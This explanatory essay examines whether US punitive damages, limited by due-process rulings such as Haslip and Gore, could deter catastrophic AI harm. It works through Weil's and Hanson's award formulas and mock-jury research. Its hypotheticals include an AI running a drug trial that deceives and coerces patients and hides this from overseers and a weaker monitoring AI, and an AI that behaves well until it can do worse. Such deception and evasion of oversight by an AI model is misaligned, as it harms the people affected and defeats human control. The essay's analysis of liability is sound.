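# Constitutional limits on punitive damages and the deterrence of catastrophic AI harm

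## What are punitive damages, and why is catastrophic AI harm hard for them?

Punitive damages are money that a US court orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation for the loss it caused, to punish it and discourage others from doing the same. They have long been part of state law but are fairly rare and usually modest. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that, in a national sample of state civil trials from 2005, 30% of winning plaintiffs who asked for punitive damages got them. The median award was $64,000, and 13% of awards were $1 million or more.

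Some legal scholars now want to use punitive damages to deter AI catastrophes. An AI system might one day kill a million people, or everyone, and no lawsuit afterwards could make its developer pay for that. These scholars would therefore make developers pay earlier, when a system does limited damage in a way that could have been catastrophic. The awards would run to billions of dollars, but the Constitution, state statutes and appeal judges tend to keep punitive damages small relative to the plaintiff's actual loss.

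### Tort suits

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a car crash or a botched operation. The victim, called the plaintiff, sues whoever was responsible and asks for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the states make most tort law, and judges developed many of its main principles case by case. The plaintiff has to show only that her version is more likely true than not. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* points out that this is a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which criminal cases require.

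Negligence is carelessness that hurts someone. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused her injury, as when a driver looks at a phone instead of the road. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the injuries he causes even if he took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Sellers of defective products also face a form of strict liability.

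Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, since no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. He had earlier argued in Lawfare, with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, that developers' broad duty of care already covers how they build, store and release a system. Plaintiffs have begun to sue. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of rushing the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases over harm to teenagers.

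Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about the scope of negligence. Weil observes that when someone hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. By the same logic, a developer that ran all the standard tests and then released a dangerous model anyway would probably not be liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 2014 that a drug company can breach its duty of care simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and under California's standard jury instruction, jurors just consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan seems to be right, at least about a model that no careful firm would have released. But negligence alone entitles a plaintiff only to compensation, not to punitive damages.

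### Compensation and punishment

Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the plaintiff's loss. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to someone's property may owe the owner $3,000. They can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to put a dollar figure on. Punitive damages are added on top for conduct that the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (2010) describes as particularly egregious. In practice, the plaintiff has to show malice or recklessness, as Weil explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Malice means, roughly, that the defendant wanted to do harm, and recklessness means that the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway.

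The judge decides questions of law, including whether punitive damages are available at all, and the jury decides questions of fact, including the amount. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip* (1991), for example, an insurance agent had misappropriated his clients' premiums and their health cover had lapsed. They sued the agent's company, and the trial judge told the jury that it could award punitive damages if it found fraud. Under the traditional instruction, which the casebook chapter *Punitive Damages* reproduces, the jury is asked to consider how grave the wrong was and what is needed to deter similar wrongs. Because this instruction is vague and contains no tariff or formula, the jury can award a very large amount, and judges feel entitled to scrutinize the amount afterwards.

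### Why the threat of paying makes a firm careful

The economic case for tort law is that it gives companies a reason to account for the risks they impose on others, and it has little to do with punishment. A company that trains and releases a powerful AI system endangers people who neither built nor bought it. The product's price leaves out that risk, which economists call an externality. If the company expects to pay for whatever harm it causes, it will count the risk among its own costs.

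Suppose an AI release has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $500 million of harm. The company's expected damages are $5 million. Testing that halves the chance would reduce them by $2.5 million, so the company will pay for the testing if it costs $2 million but not if it costs $3 million. Those choices are also best for society, because the testing spares victims an expected $2.5 million of harm. The government does not need to know what the test is or whether it works. Weil considers this the main attraction of liability for AI, where most of the expertise is inside the companies and even they do not yet know how to build reliably safe systems.

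Liability doesn't suit every externality. A gasoline tax handles the harm from car exhaust better, because nobody can trace one person's asthma to one car. Weil expects AI harms to be more like car crashes, with identifiable victims and a particular system that caused the harm.

### Where the threat runs out

The reasoning in the testing example depends on the company actually paying. For the worst outcomes it would not.

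One obstacle is that a company cannot pay more than it owns plus what its insurers will cover. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when that total is less than what a court orders. Weil told AXRP that, as he understands it, liability policies top out at around $10 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so at that rate the largest policy would cover a thousand deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

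Bankruptcy after the event is bad for the victims, obviously, but the damage to incentives comes earlier. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable and carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Give the developer $500 billion, to make it concrete. Under strict liability it stands to lose $5 billion on average whichever it picks, since a disaster takes everything it has and no more. The expected harm to everyone else rises from $10 billion to $50 billion. The developer has every reason to take the more profitable route. (Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed this judgment-proof problem in 1986. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence does somewhat better here than strict liability, because a careful firm has some chance of owing nothing.)

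An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that neither the developer nor any insurer could pay for it. The threshold is unsettled. Weil set it at $1 trillion in his law review article, but on the podcast he suggested starting much lower and letting a developer raise it by showing that it can buy a bigger policy.

The other obstacle is that courts may not be functioning after a catastrophe. Human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. A lesser catastrophe might still disrupt society so badly that no court is operating, which would reduce the developer's liability from everything it owns to nothing. The developer's owners would suffer along with everyone else, which gives them some reason to take care, but Weil argues that the prospect of losing one's own life does not influence a decision as much as the loss of eight billion lives should.

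Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios too catastrophic for compensation. This is a premise of the proposal rather than a finding, and anyone who thinks such scenarios are fanciful will see little wrong with ordinary damages. But if the premise is right, a developer could compensate every victim who reached court and still have paid for only a small part of the risk it took.

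### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes adding the missing liability to near-miss cases. A near miss is an incident that could have been a catastrophe but did only practically compensable harm, meaning harm small enough that a court can order payment and the plaintiff can collect it. The jury would award ordinary compensation, then add punitive damages to reflect the expected uninsurable harm, which is the size of the possible catastrophe multiplied by the chance the developer took of causing it. Weil turns this into a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2024) also recommends expanding punitive damages to address catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Weil argued for the proposal again in February 2026 in a public talk at Harvard Law School, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic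 AI Risk*.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) works through the standard illustration, a drug trial, with figures. A company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly. Instead of reporting this, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides what it is doing from its human overseers and from a second, less capable AI that monitors it. The drug makes the patients very ill, and they sue.

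The system's deployers did not want it to do this, and its behavior came to light during one trial. A system with more ambitious goals or a better understanding of its situation might have behaved well for years, until it had the chance to do something far worse. The deployers probably could not have been confident in advance that any failure would be small. Weil therefore treats the episode as a sample of a larger danger.

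Suppose 100 patients each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensation, and the jury finds that the deployment also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion. If punitive damages equal that amount and are split evenly among the patients, each receives $20 million, or 200 times their compensation.

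Nearly all of that award depends on the 0.2% estimate, and a recruiting scandal provides no basis for choosing that number. Weil admits that estimating it is a formidable challenge. He answers in part that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on a similar guess, and that a jury makes its guess later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. Each side would bring experts, and the jurors would have to estimate the risk the developer should have foreseen when it deployed the system, without giving too much weight to what happened afterward. They would often be wrong, but Weil is not very concerned as long as they err in both directions, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This argument is stronger than his case for the 0.2% itself, but it requires that juries not consistently favor or disfavor AI companies, and he offers no evidence on whether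 they do.

The requirement of malice or recklessness is also hard to meet. The AI lied to the patients, and the company may have been only careless or unlucky. Weil would drop the requirement for uninsurable risks. Ramakrishnan thinks that even under current law, a developer would invite a punitive award if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

### A running example

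The risk figures Weil used on AXRP are more extreme than those of the drug trial. In the example, an AI system does $100 million of compensable harm, and its release also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth.

A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life. A 1 in 1 million chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. The expected uninsurable harm is therefore $81 billion, 810 times the compensation. Almost all of it comes from the chance of extinction, which is also the figure experts would dispute most. A jury that put that chance at one in a billion would arrive at a total of $1.08 billion. The value assigned to a life is also disputable. Weil notes that tort awards for a death tend to be lower than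 the regulators' $10 million, partly because tort law leaves out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

Before the developer parts with any of the $81 billion, the award has to pass through six stages.

1. **Threshold of fault.** Under current law the plaintiff needs evidence of malice or recklessness. Without it the judge will not let the jury consider punitive damages.
2. **The jury's figure.** The jury picks a number, after hearing the experts.
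3. **Damage cap.** Some states have a statute that sets a ceiling on punitive awards, whatever the jury decides.
4. **Constitutional review.** Judges ask whether the award is so large that it violates due process. The Supreme Court has given them three tests, known as guideposts, and one of these looks at the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.
5. **Appeal.** A higher court can reduce the award or throw it out. The trial judge may already have cut it, usually by offering the plaintiff a choice between a smaller sum and a new trial, a step called remittitur. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a fraud case against an insurer reprinted in *Substantive Due Process*, the jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages and the trial court brought that down to $25 million before any appeal.
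6. **Collection.** The developer or its insurer has to have the money.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to guess at all of this in advance, along with the chance that anyone sues and the years the case would take. It would then weigh its expected payout after appeal, rather than the jury's original award, against the profit from release.

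## How large would an award have to be to deter a catastrophe?

A company that pays for only some of the harm it does will take too few precautions, unless it pays extra when a court does hold it liable. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell based a rule for setting awards on this idea in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998). They argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm.

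### The multiplier

Suppose a factory leak does H dollars of harm to the neighbors, and there is a probability p that the factory will have to pay for it. If the court sets total damages at D, the factory expects to pay p × D per leak. It will treat the neighbors' losses as its own when that expected payment equals the harm:

p × D = H, so D = H/p

Compensation makes up H of the total. The punitive part is the rest, H/p − H. Dividing it by H gives the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages:

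ratio = (1 − p)/p

If each leak does $100,000 of harm and the factory pays for one leak in four, total damages should be $400,000. Of that, $300,000 is punitive, a 3:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The factory then pays, in one case, for all the harm done by four leaks. The ratio would be zero if the factory always paid and 99:1 if it paid for one leak in a hundred.

Miceli and Stone (2010), in *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages*, repeat this derivation and list some of the ways injurers escape liability. The victim may be unable to prove what caused the injury, the lawsuit may cost more than it would bring in, or the injurer may hide. As p approaches zero, the punitive award grows without limit, so Polinsky and Shavell thought caps inappropriate unless juries are systematically biased. But in Miceli and Stone's model, larger awards attract more lawsuits,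 which are expensive for both sides, so the best award leaves the injurer slightly underdeterred and a cap may be justified. However, the case for a cap weakens as the harm per accident grows, so the model gives little support for capping awards for catastrophic AI harm.

This calculation does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that courts should impose punitive damages even without egregious behavior if the defendant escaped liability earlier, whether by design or by luck. Courts mostly consider whether the defendant was malicious or reckless, not how likely it was to escape liability. Weil's proposal to drop the malice requirement for AI is less unusual in economics than in law.

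For human extinction, though, p is zero, so H/p is undefined. The award has to be for a near miss instead, and the problem is then how large that award should be.

### Hanson's formula

In his blog post *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested making AI owners pay for near misses. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control before they notice anything wrong, and then kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He reasoned that the scenario requires many specific things to happen together, so for every complete disaster there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners have to pay more the closer the miss, they will also work to avoid the disaster.

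He proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and total damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, so that even trivial harm would cost the owner something. F is a number greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, it acted as an agent, it had a wide scope of tasks, it deceived people on purpose, its owners monitored it negligently, its values changed greatly, it fought its owners for control of itself, and it stole property from people other than its owners.

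Hanson left M and F open for debate, but the size of the award depends heavily on F. In the running example, compensation plus the expected uninsurable harm comes to $81.1 billion, which is 811 times the $100 million of compensable harm. Ignoring M, the award would reach that total with an F of about 2.3 if the AI met all eight conditions, or about 5.3 if it met only four. If a legislature chose the higher value, the award for the same $100 million of harm would be roughly $66 trillion when all eight conditions were met.

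The drug trial shows the opposite problem. The AI acted as an agent and deceived patients on purpose, and its owners may have monitored it negligently. With F at 2.3 and $10 million of harm, total damages would be about $53 million if two conditions were met, or $122 million if three were. Weil's own approach gave $2 billion in punitive damages.

Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a court would still have to decide what to do about an AI that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also finds it arbitrary to use the number of conditions met as an exponent, and he isn't persuaded that every condition should have the same weight. He does like the idea of a mechanical rule, which a legislature could write into a statute. He would accept one if someone found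 a good formula whose inputs a jury could easily estimate, but he did not think anyone had.

### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil starts from the risk instead. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

where:

- S is the punitive award to that plaintiff.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, in dollars. (Hanson's N was a count of conditions.)
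- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the conduct, to everyone.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

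The jury puts a dollar value on the catastrophe, divides that amount among the plaintiffs in proportion to their losses, and then gives more to the plaintiffs whose injuries were most like the catastrophe.

In the running example, N is $81 billion and CT is $100 million. Suppose for the moment that every injury has the same elasticity, so that EP/EA is 1. A plaintiff who lost $1 million gets 1% of N, or $810 million. All the plaintiffs together get $81 billion, a ratio of 810:1. Without the extinction term, N is $1 billion, the same plaintiff gets $10 million, and the ratio is 10:1.

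Suppose that half of the $100 million came from the AI deceiving people, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the deceived plaintiffs share $81 billion × 0.5 × (1/0.6), or $67.5 billion, and the others share $13.5 billion. The elasticities affect only how the total is divided among plaintiffs. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.05, the developer would still owe the full $81 billion, although making the product safer for those plaintiffs would hardly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Weil intends to award punitive damages only for harms correlated with the uninsurable risk, which would presumably exclude the worst of these cases, but the formula has no term for how strong the correlation must be.

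This design is meant to reward precautions against extinction. Halving the chance of extinction saves a developer $40 billion, even if the ordinary harm stays the same, while halving only the ordinary harm saves it $50 million in compensation and nothing in punitive damages. But Weil concedes that a developer who eliminates the compensable harm altogether pays nothing, however dangerous its system remains.

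Weil's rule can be read as a version of the Polinsky-Shavell multiplier, (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of the expected harm for which a court can award compensation. Here p is $100 million out of $81.1 billion, or about 0.12%, so the multiplier is 810.

### When the small harm was itself unlikely

The calculation so far assumes that the $100 million of harm was certain to happen. Suppose instead that it had a probability q of happening, and that otherwise there would have been no harm and no lawsuit. A developer looking ahead expects to pay q × S in punitive damages. For that to equal N, the award S must be N/q.

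If q is 0.1, the award in the running example has to be $810 billion, a ratio of 8,100:1. An award of $81 billion would give an expected payment of only $8.1 billion, and the developer would ignore nine tenths of the risk.

Weil's formula gives the right answer if CT is an expected figure, as he defines it. A 1-in-10 chance of $100 million of harm is an expected harm of $10 million. If that harm occurs, the plaintiffs' losses are ten times CT, and the formula gives $81 billion × 100/10, or $810 billion. The formula also works in general because, before the release, the expected value of all the plaintiffs' losses is CT by definition, so the expected value of all the punitive awards is N.

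But Weil says a jury should not find it difficult to estimate CT. The system will presumably be off the market by then, so the jury need only work out how much legally compensable harm it "has actually done". That is a different quantity, and using it makes CT $100 million, brings the award down to $81 billion, and removes the factor of ten. The two figures agree when some harm was nearly certain, as it may be with a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. They differ when the failure was rare, as one would expect a warning of catastrophe to be.

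| Chance of extinction | Award if the small harm was certain (equal to N) | Award if it had a 1-in-10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $81 billion (810:1) | $810 billion (8,100:1) |
| 1 in 10 million | $9 billion (90:1) | $90 billion (900:1) |
| 1 in 100 million | $1.8 billion (18:1) | $18 billion (180:1) |
| None | $1 billion (10:1) | $10 billion (100:1) |

All four rows include the 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, and they count only people alive now. Weil mentioned on AXRP that extinction would also destroy all future civilization, and a jury that put a value on that would award more. If some of the injured never sue, the ordinary multiplier also applies. When only half of the compensable harm reaches a court, the awards have to double.

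In principle, the jury can correct for this by also estimating q and dividing by it. This is hard in practice because jurors must judge how likely an accident was when all they know for certain is that it happened.

### Where the numbers would come from

Weil's plan for estimating N relies on model evaluations, which are tests that developers or outside organizations run to find out what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and another to estimate the probability that a capable system would do it.

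Suppose evaluators found a 2% chance that a model could design a pathogen able to kill a million people, and a 0.5% chance that such a model would release one. Multiplying the two gives the 1 in 10,000 chance in the running example, and an expected harm of $1 billion. Adding up the tested pathways gives a minimum for N, since there may be others that nobody thought to test. Weil would also have evaluators look for more general signs of danger, such as a tendency to seek power or resist shutdown.

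N is the risk at the time of release, so the evaluators may use the accident to decide which pathways to examine, but not to raise or lower their probabilities. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value for N. A jury would choose a value from the range that a reasonable person could have reached.

Evaluations could plausibly provide the 2% figure. The 0.5% figure is harder to estimate because it concerns what a system would do when the stakes are real, and the extinction figure is harder still. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a failure occurs less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

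Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the awards Weil proposes may violate due process. Trout also argues that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be difficult to find, and that with so much uncertainty, courts' estimates of the correlation will leave out relevant information and will probably be ad hoc and vary widely from case to case. Developers then get a noisy and very indirect signal about what to fix. Trout thinks a developer might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

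Trout would have developers pay the government a fee for every large training run, before any harm occurs. The fee would be based on a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted and, under certain assumptions, makes honesty the best strategy. The fee would not depend on the unpredictable outcome of a trial, but the experts would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

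Weil's reply that unbiased jury errors average out holds for a company that is indifferent to risk and can pay any award. A developer worth $50 billion that faces a certain award of $81 billion would lose $50 billion. If it instead faces even odds of nothing or $162 billion, the average award is the same, but it would lose $50 billion only half the time, so its expected loss falls to $25 billion and the deterrent is halved.

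Errors can also make managers too cautious. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) point out in *Assessing Punitive Damages* that a small risk of an extremely high award tends to have this effect on managers who are risk-averse. Unbiased errors may therefore be tolerable, depending on how risk-averse the managers facing them are.

### What mock jurors do with probabilities

Psychologists can test whether juries' errors are unbiased. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade ran a series of experiments on people eligible for jury service.

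In the 1997 study, 899 people in Austin, Texas, read about personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was on a scale from 0 to 6, some rated how severely the defendant should be punished on a similar scale, and some chose an award in dollars. People using the rating scales agreed closely about which cases were worse, regardless of race, sex, income, age and education. People did not agree about dollar amounts, and when the researchers drew random groups of twelve and took each group's median award, one group's median was a very poor predictor of another's. The researchers attributed this to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no reference point for the size of a moderate award.

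In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (1999), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman then tested the multiplier itself. They recruited 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and gave each three injury cases. In one, a patient had suffered serious complications after an operation on a broken leg, and the hospital had ignored earlier complaints about the surgeon. The defendant had already paid $200,000 in compensation and made about $150 million a year. The only number that varied was how often a company in this position ends up paying its victims, which was 1 time in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. The instructions mentioned deterrence but did not tell participants to use a formula.

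| How often the company pays | Punitive award under the multiplier | Mock jurors' typical award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $893,769 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,268 |
| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |

The jurors' awards barely moved, and the small differences were statistically insignificant. Under the multiplier, the award at 1 in 100 should have been almost 25 times the award at 1 in 5. (The jurors' figures are averages of logarithms converted back to dollars, so they describe a typical juror. A handful of enormous awards would make the ordinary average higher.)

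These results are awkward for Weil's argument. The typical mock juror awarded slightly too much when the company was relatively likely to be caught, but about 1/22 of the right amount when it was almost never caught. If real jurors behaved the same way, their awards would be too small where the multiplier is largest, and the multiplier for an AI near miss is very large.

Sunstein and colleagues also asked 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economics of deterrence, about officials and judges who raise penalties for violations that are hard to detect and lower them for those that are easy to detect. Substantial majorities rejected such policies, which suggests that people hadn't simply missed the connection between penalties and the chance of detection.

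Jurors do not seem to apply the formula correctly even when they are given it. For *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked 353 jury-eligible people to apply numerical instructions for punitive damages to a series of cases, and only a small minority came up with the right award. When the plaintiff's lawyer named a figure, or the media had covered similar awards, people dropped the formula and started from those figures instead. In later experiments, described in *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency*, mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions. They also punished companies for having weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it, which is what liability is supposed to make companies do. Jurors might likewise punish an AI developer for having commissioned a careful estimate of its own extinction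 risk.

Real juries deliberate, and deliberation made verdicts less predictable in an experiment by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman. For *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, they put 3,048 people into 509 mock juries of about six and recorded what each person thought before the discussion. Deliberation made large awards larger and small ones smaller. In 21% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with.

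Exxon paid for much of the work by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive verdict over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though the researchers state that it bears no responsibility for their conclusions. The results also have critics. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found real verdicts fairly predictable from the size of the compensatory award, at least on a logarithmic scale. Sunstein and colleagues accept this, but reply that the dollar amount is what matters to defendants. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticizes separate research by Reid Hastie and Viscusi on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been likely all along. He thinks this research fails as a social-science case for taking power away from juries.

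Even the reassuring finding about real verdicts is a problem for Weil. If juries base punitive damages mainly on the compensatory award, they will award little for a near miss that hurt few people, no matter how much worse it could have been.

The lowest probability in these experiments was 1 in 100, ten thousand times the chance of extinction assumed in the running example. People who ignored a twentyfold difference between ordinary fractions seem unlikely to respond correctly to the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, which changes the extinction term from $80 billion to $80 million. If jurors take their lead from whatever figure the plaintiff's lawyer mentions, the award may depend more on how much the lawyer dares to ask for than on the evaluators' tests. Jurors might do better in a real trial, which would be longer and would let each side's experts attack the other's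 numbers, but the evidence gives no particular reason to expect it.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest that if deterrence is the goal, an expert body might set punitive awards, or at least guide the judges who do. For AI, a jury could decide liability and compensation while a panel of specialists estimated N and q. The specialists would also disagree, but they would at least take account of differences in order of magnitude.

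### Would such awards stop useful AI?

An award based on expected harm is meant to stop some releases. On AXRP, Weil described a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion, but the expected harm to everyone else is $80 billion, as in the running example. The company should therefore wait, perhaps for six months until better safety tools exist, and full liability would give it a reason to do so.

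The conclusion depends on the probability being right. If the real chance were 1 in 2 million, the expected harm would be $40 billion and the release would be worth it. But a developer that expected a jury to put the chance at 1 in a million would not go ahead. Estimates of this risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

Even a perfectly accurate award could deter too much, because the company bears all of the harm but does not receive all of the benefit. Suppose the system is also worth $60 billion to its users beyond what they pay for it, in cures or cheaper research. The world stands to gain $110 billion and lose $80 billion, but the company stays out because it would bear the whole loss and receive only $50 billion of the gain. A subsidy for useful AI could correct this, but the government would then have to judge which AI is useful, and liability was attractive because it didn't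 require that sort of knowledge from the government.

Sunstein and colleagues think the danger of overdeterrence is greatest where the defendant was merely negligent. Society loses nothing of value when people are deterred from injuring others on purpose, but a careless company was usually doing something useful. Weil would award punitive damages without malice or recklessness, so his proposal covers the cases where they consider such awards hardest to defend. Sunstein and colleagues also warn that regulators and prosecutors already set penalties higher to account for offenders who escape, so a punitive award that makes the same adjustment again will be too large.

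Most experience with punitive damages suggests that they may deter little. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), Viscusi compared accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other outcomes in states that allow punitive damages and states that don't. He found no significant deterrent effect, and concluded that punitive damages do substantial economic harm by imposing random penalties. This is evidence against assuming that larger awards automatically lead to more safety. It is weaker evidence about an AI developer facing $81 billion, because the awards in those states were mostly small and rare, and a sensible company could disregard them.

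Critics of AI liability usually object that it would harm innovation. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a moratorium would replace the beginnings of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Both may be right. A rule that charges $81 billion would not burden a small developer with a harmless product, but the developer might still have to pay experts to prove it is harmless.

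A LessWrong post that shares Hanson's title, *Foom Liability*, takes the objection furthest. Its author's first reaction was that the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. That would be true only if developers had to carry insurance for the whole award. Without that requirement, an $81 billion award would threaten a company that has only $1 billion no more than a $2 billion award would. On reflection, the author thought liability would be a modest improvement on any likely ban or pause, and suggested that the most ambitious AI companies carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Insurance of $100 billion would cover the award in the running example if the $100 million of harm was certain to happen. If the harm had a 1-in-10 chance of happening, it would cover about an eighth of the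 award.

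## How far may a punitive award exceed the compensation?

To deter the developer in the running example, punitive damages would have to be between 10 and 8,100 times the compensation, depending on the chance of extinction and on how likely the accident was. But under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), few awards much above nine times the compensation are constitutional. Where the compensation is large, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount as the compensation.

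The limit on how far a punitive award may exceed compensation comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". Taken literally, the clause is about procedure, such as a fair hearing before an impartial judge. Under a doctrine called substantive due process, courts also use it to rule out some results even when the procedure was fair. The clause applies to a lawsuit between private parties because a state court, applying state law, orders the payment.

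Until the 1990s, the Supreme Court had not decided whether a punitive award could violate the Due Process Clause just by being too large. In 1989 it held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines does not cover damages one private party pays another. It left the due process question open because the losing company had not raised it in the lower courts.

### Haslip and the number four

Cleopatra Haslip was one of the clients whose premiums the insurance agent had kept. She worked for Roosevelt City, Alabama, and thought she still had health insurance through her job. When she was hospitalized in January 1982, she had to make a payment before she could leave. Her doctor sent his unpaid bill to a collection agency, which won a judgment against her and damaged her credit.

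Haslip sued Pacific Mutual, one of the companies the agent represented, and the jury awarded her $1,040,000 without specifying how much was punitive. In *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed, based on what her lawyer had requested, that about $200,000 was compensation and at least $840,000 was punitive, a ratio of 4.2:1. Her out-of-pocket costs were less than $4,000.

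Pacific Mutual argued that Alabama let juries set punitive damages at any amount they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by seven votes to one. It reasoned that juries had been setting punitive damages in the traditional way since long before the Fourteenth Amendment, so the method could hardly be unconstitutional. But the Court thought unlimited discretion might produce extreme results, and it looked at what had restrained this award. The trial judge had told the jurors what punitive damages were for. State law required him to record his reasons for changing the award or leaving it alone. Finally, the Alabama Supreme Court had compared the award with others and considered factors including the likely harm, any concealment and the profit from the wrong.

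In Haslip, the Court wrote that an award of more than four times the compensation might be "close to the line", but it held that this one did not cross it and affirmed the Alabama judgment. Judges have cited the 4:1 figure ever since, although the Court did not derive it from anything and it was just the ratio in that case.

### Gore and the guideposts

The Court first struck down a punitive award as too large in the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). (Three years earlier, in *TXO*, it had let through an award 526 times the compensation by counting harm that the defendant had tried to do but had not done.)

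Ira Gore, a doctor in Birmingham, Alabama, bought a new BMW for $40,750.88. Nine months later, a detailer noticed that the car had been repainted. BMW had done this at a cost of $601.37, probably because acid rain had damaged the finish on the way from Germany. Its nationwide policy was to sell a repaired car as new, without disclosing the repairs, if they cost no more than 3% of the suggested retail price.

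A former BMW dealer testified that a repainted car was worth about 10% less, so the jury set compensation at $4,000. Gore had shown that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars as new since 1983. He suggested $4 million in punitive damages, or $4,000 for each of roughly a thousand cars, and the jury agreed. The Alabama Supreme Court halved this to $2 million because the jury should not have counted sales in other states, but the award was still 500 times the compensation. Months earlier, another Alabama jury had considered the same BMW policy, awarded a similar amount of compensation and given no punitive damages.

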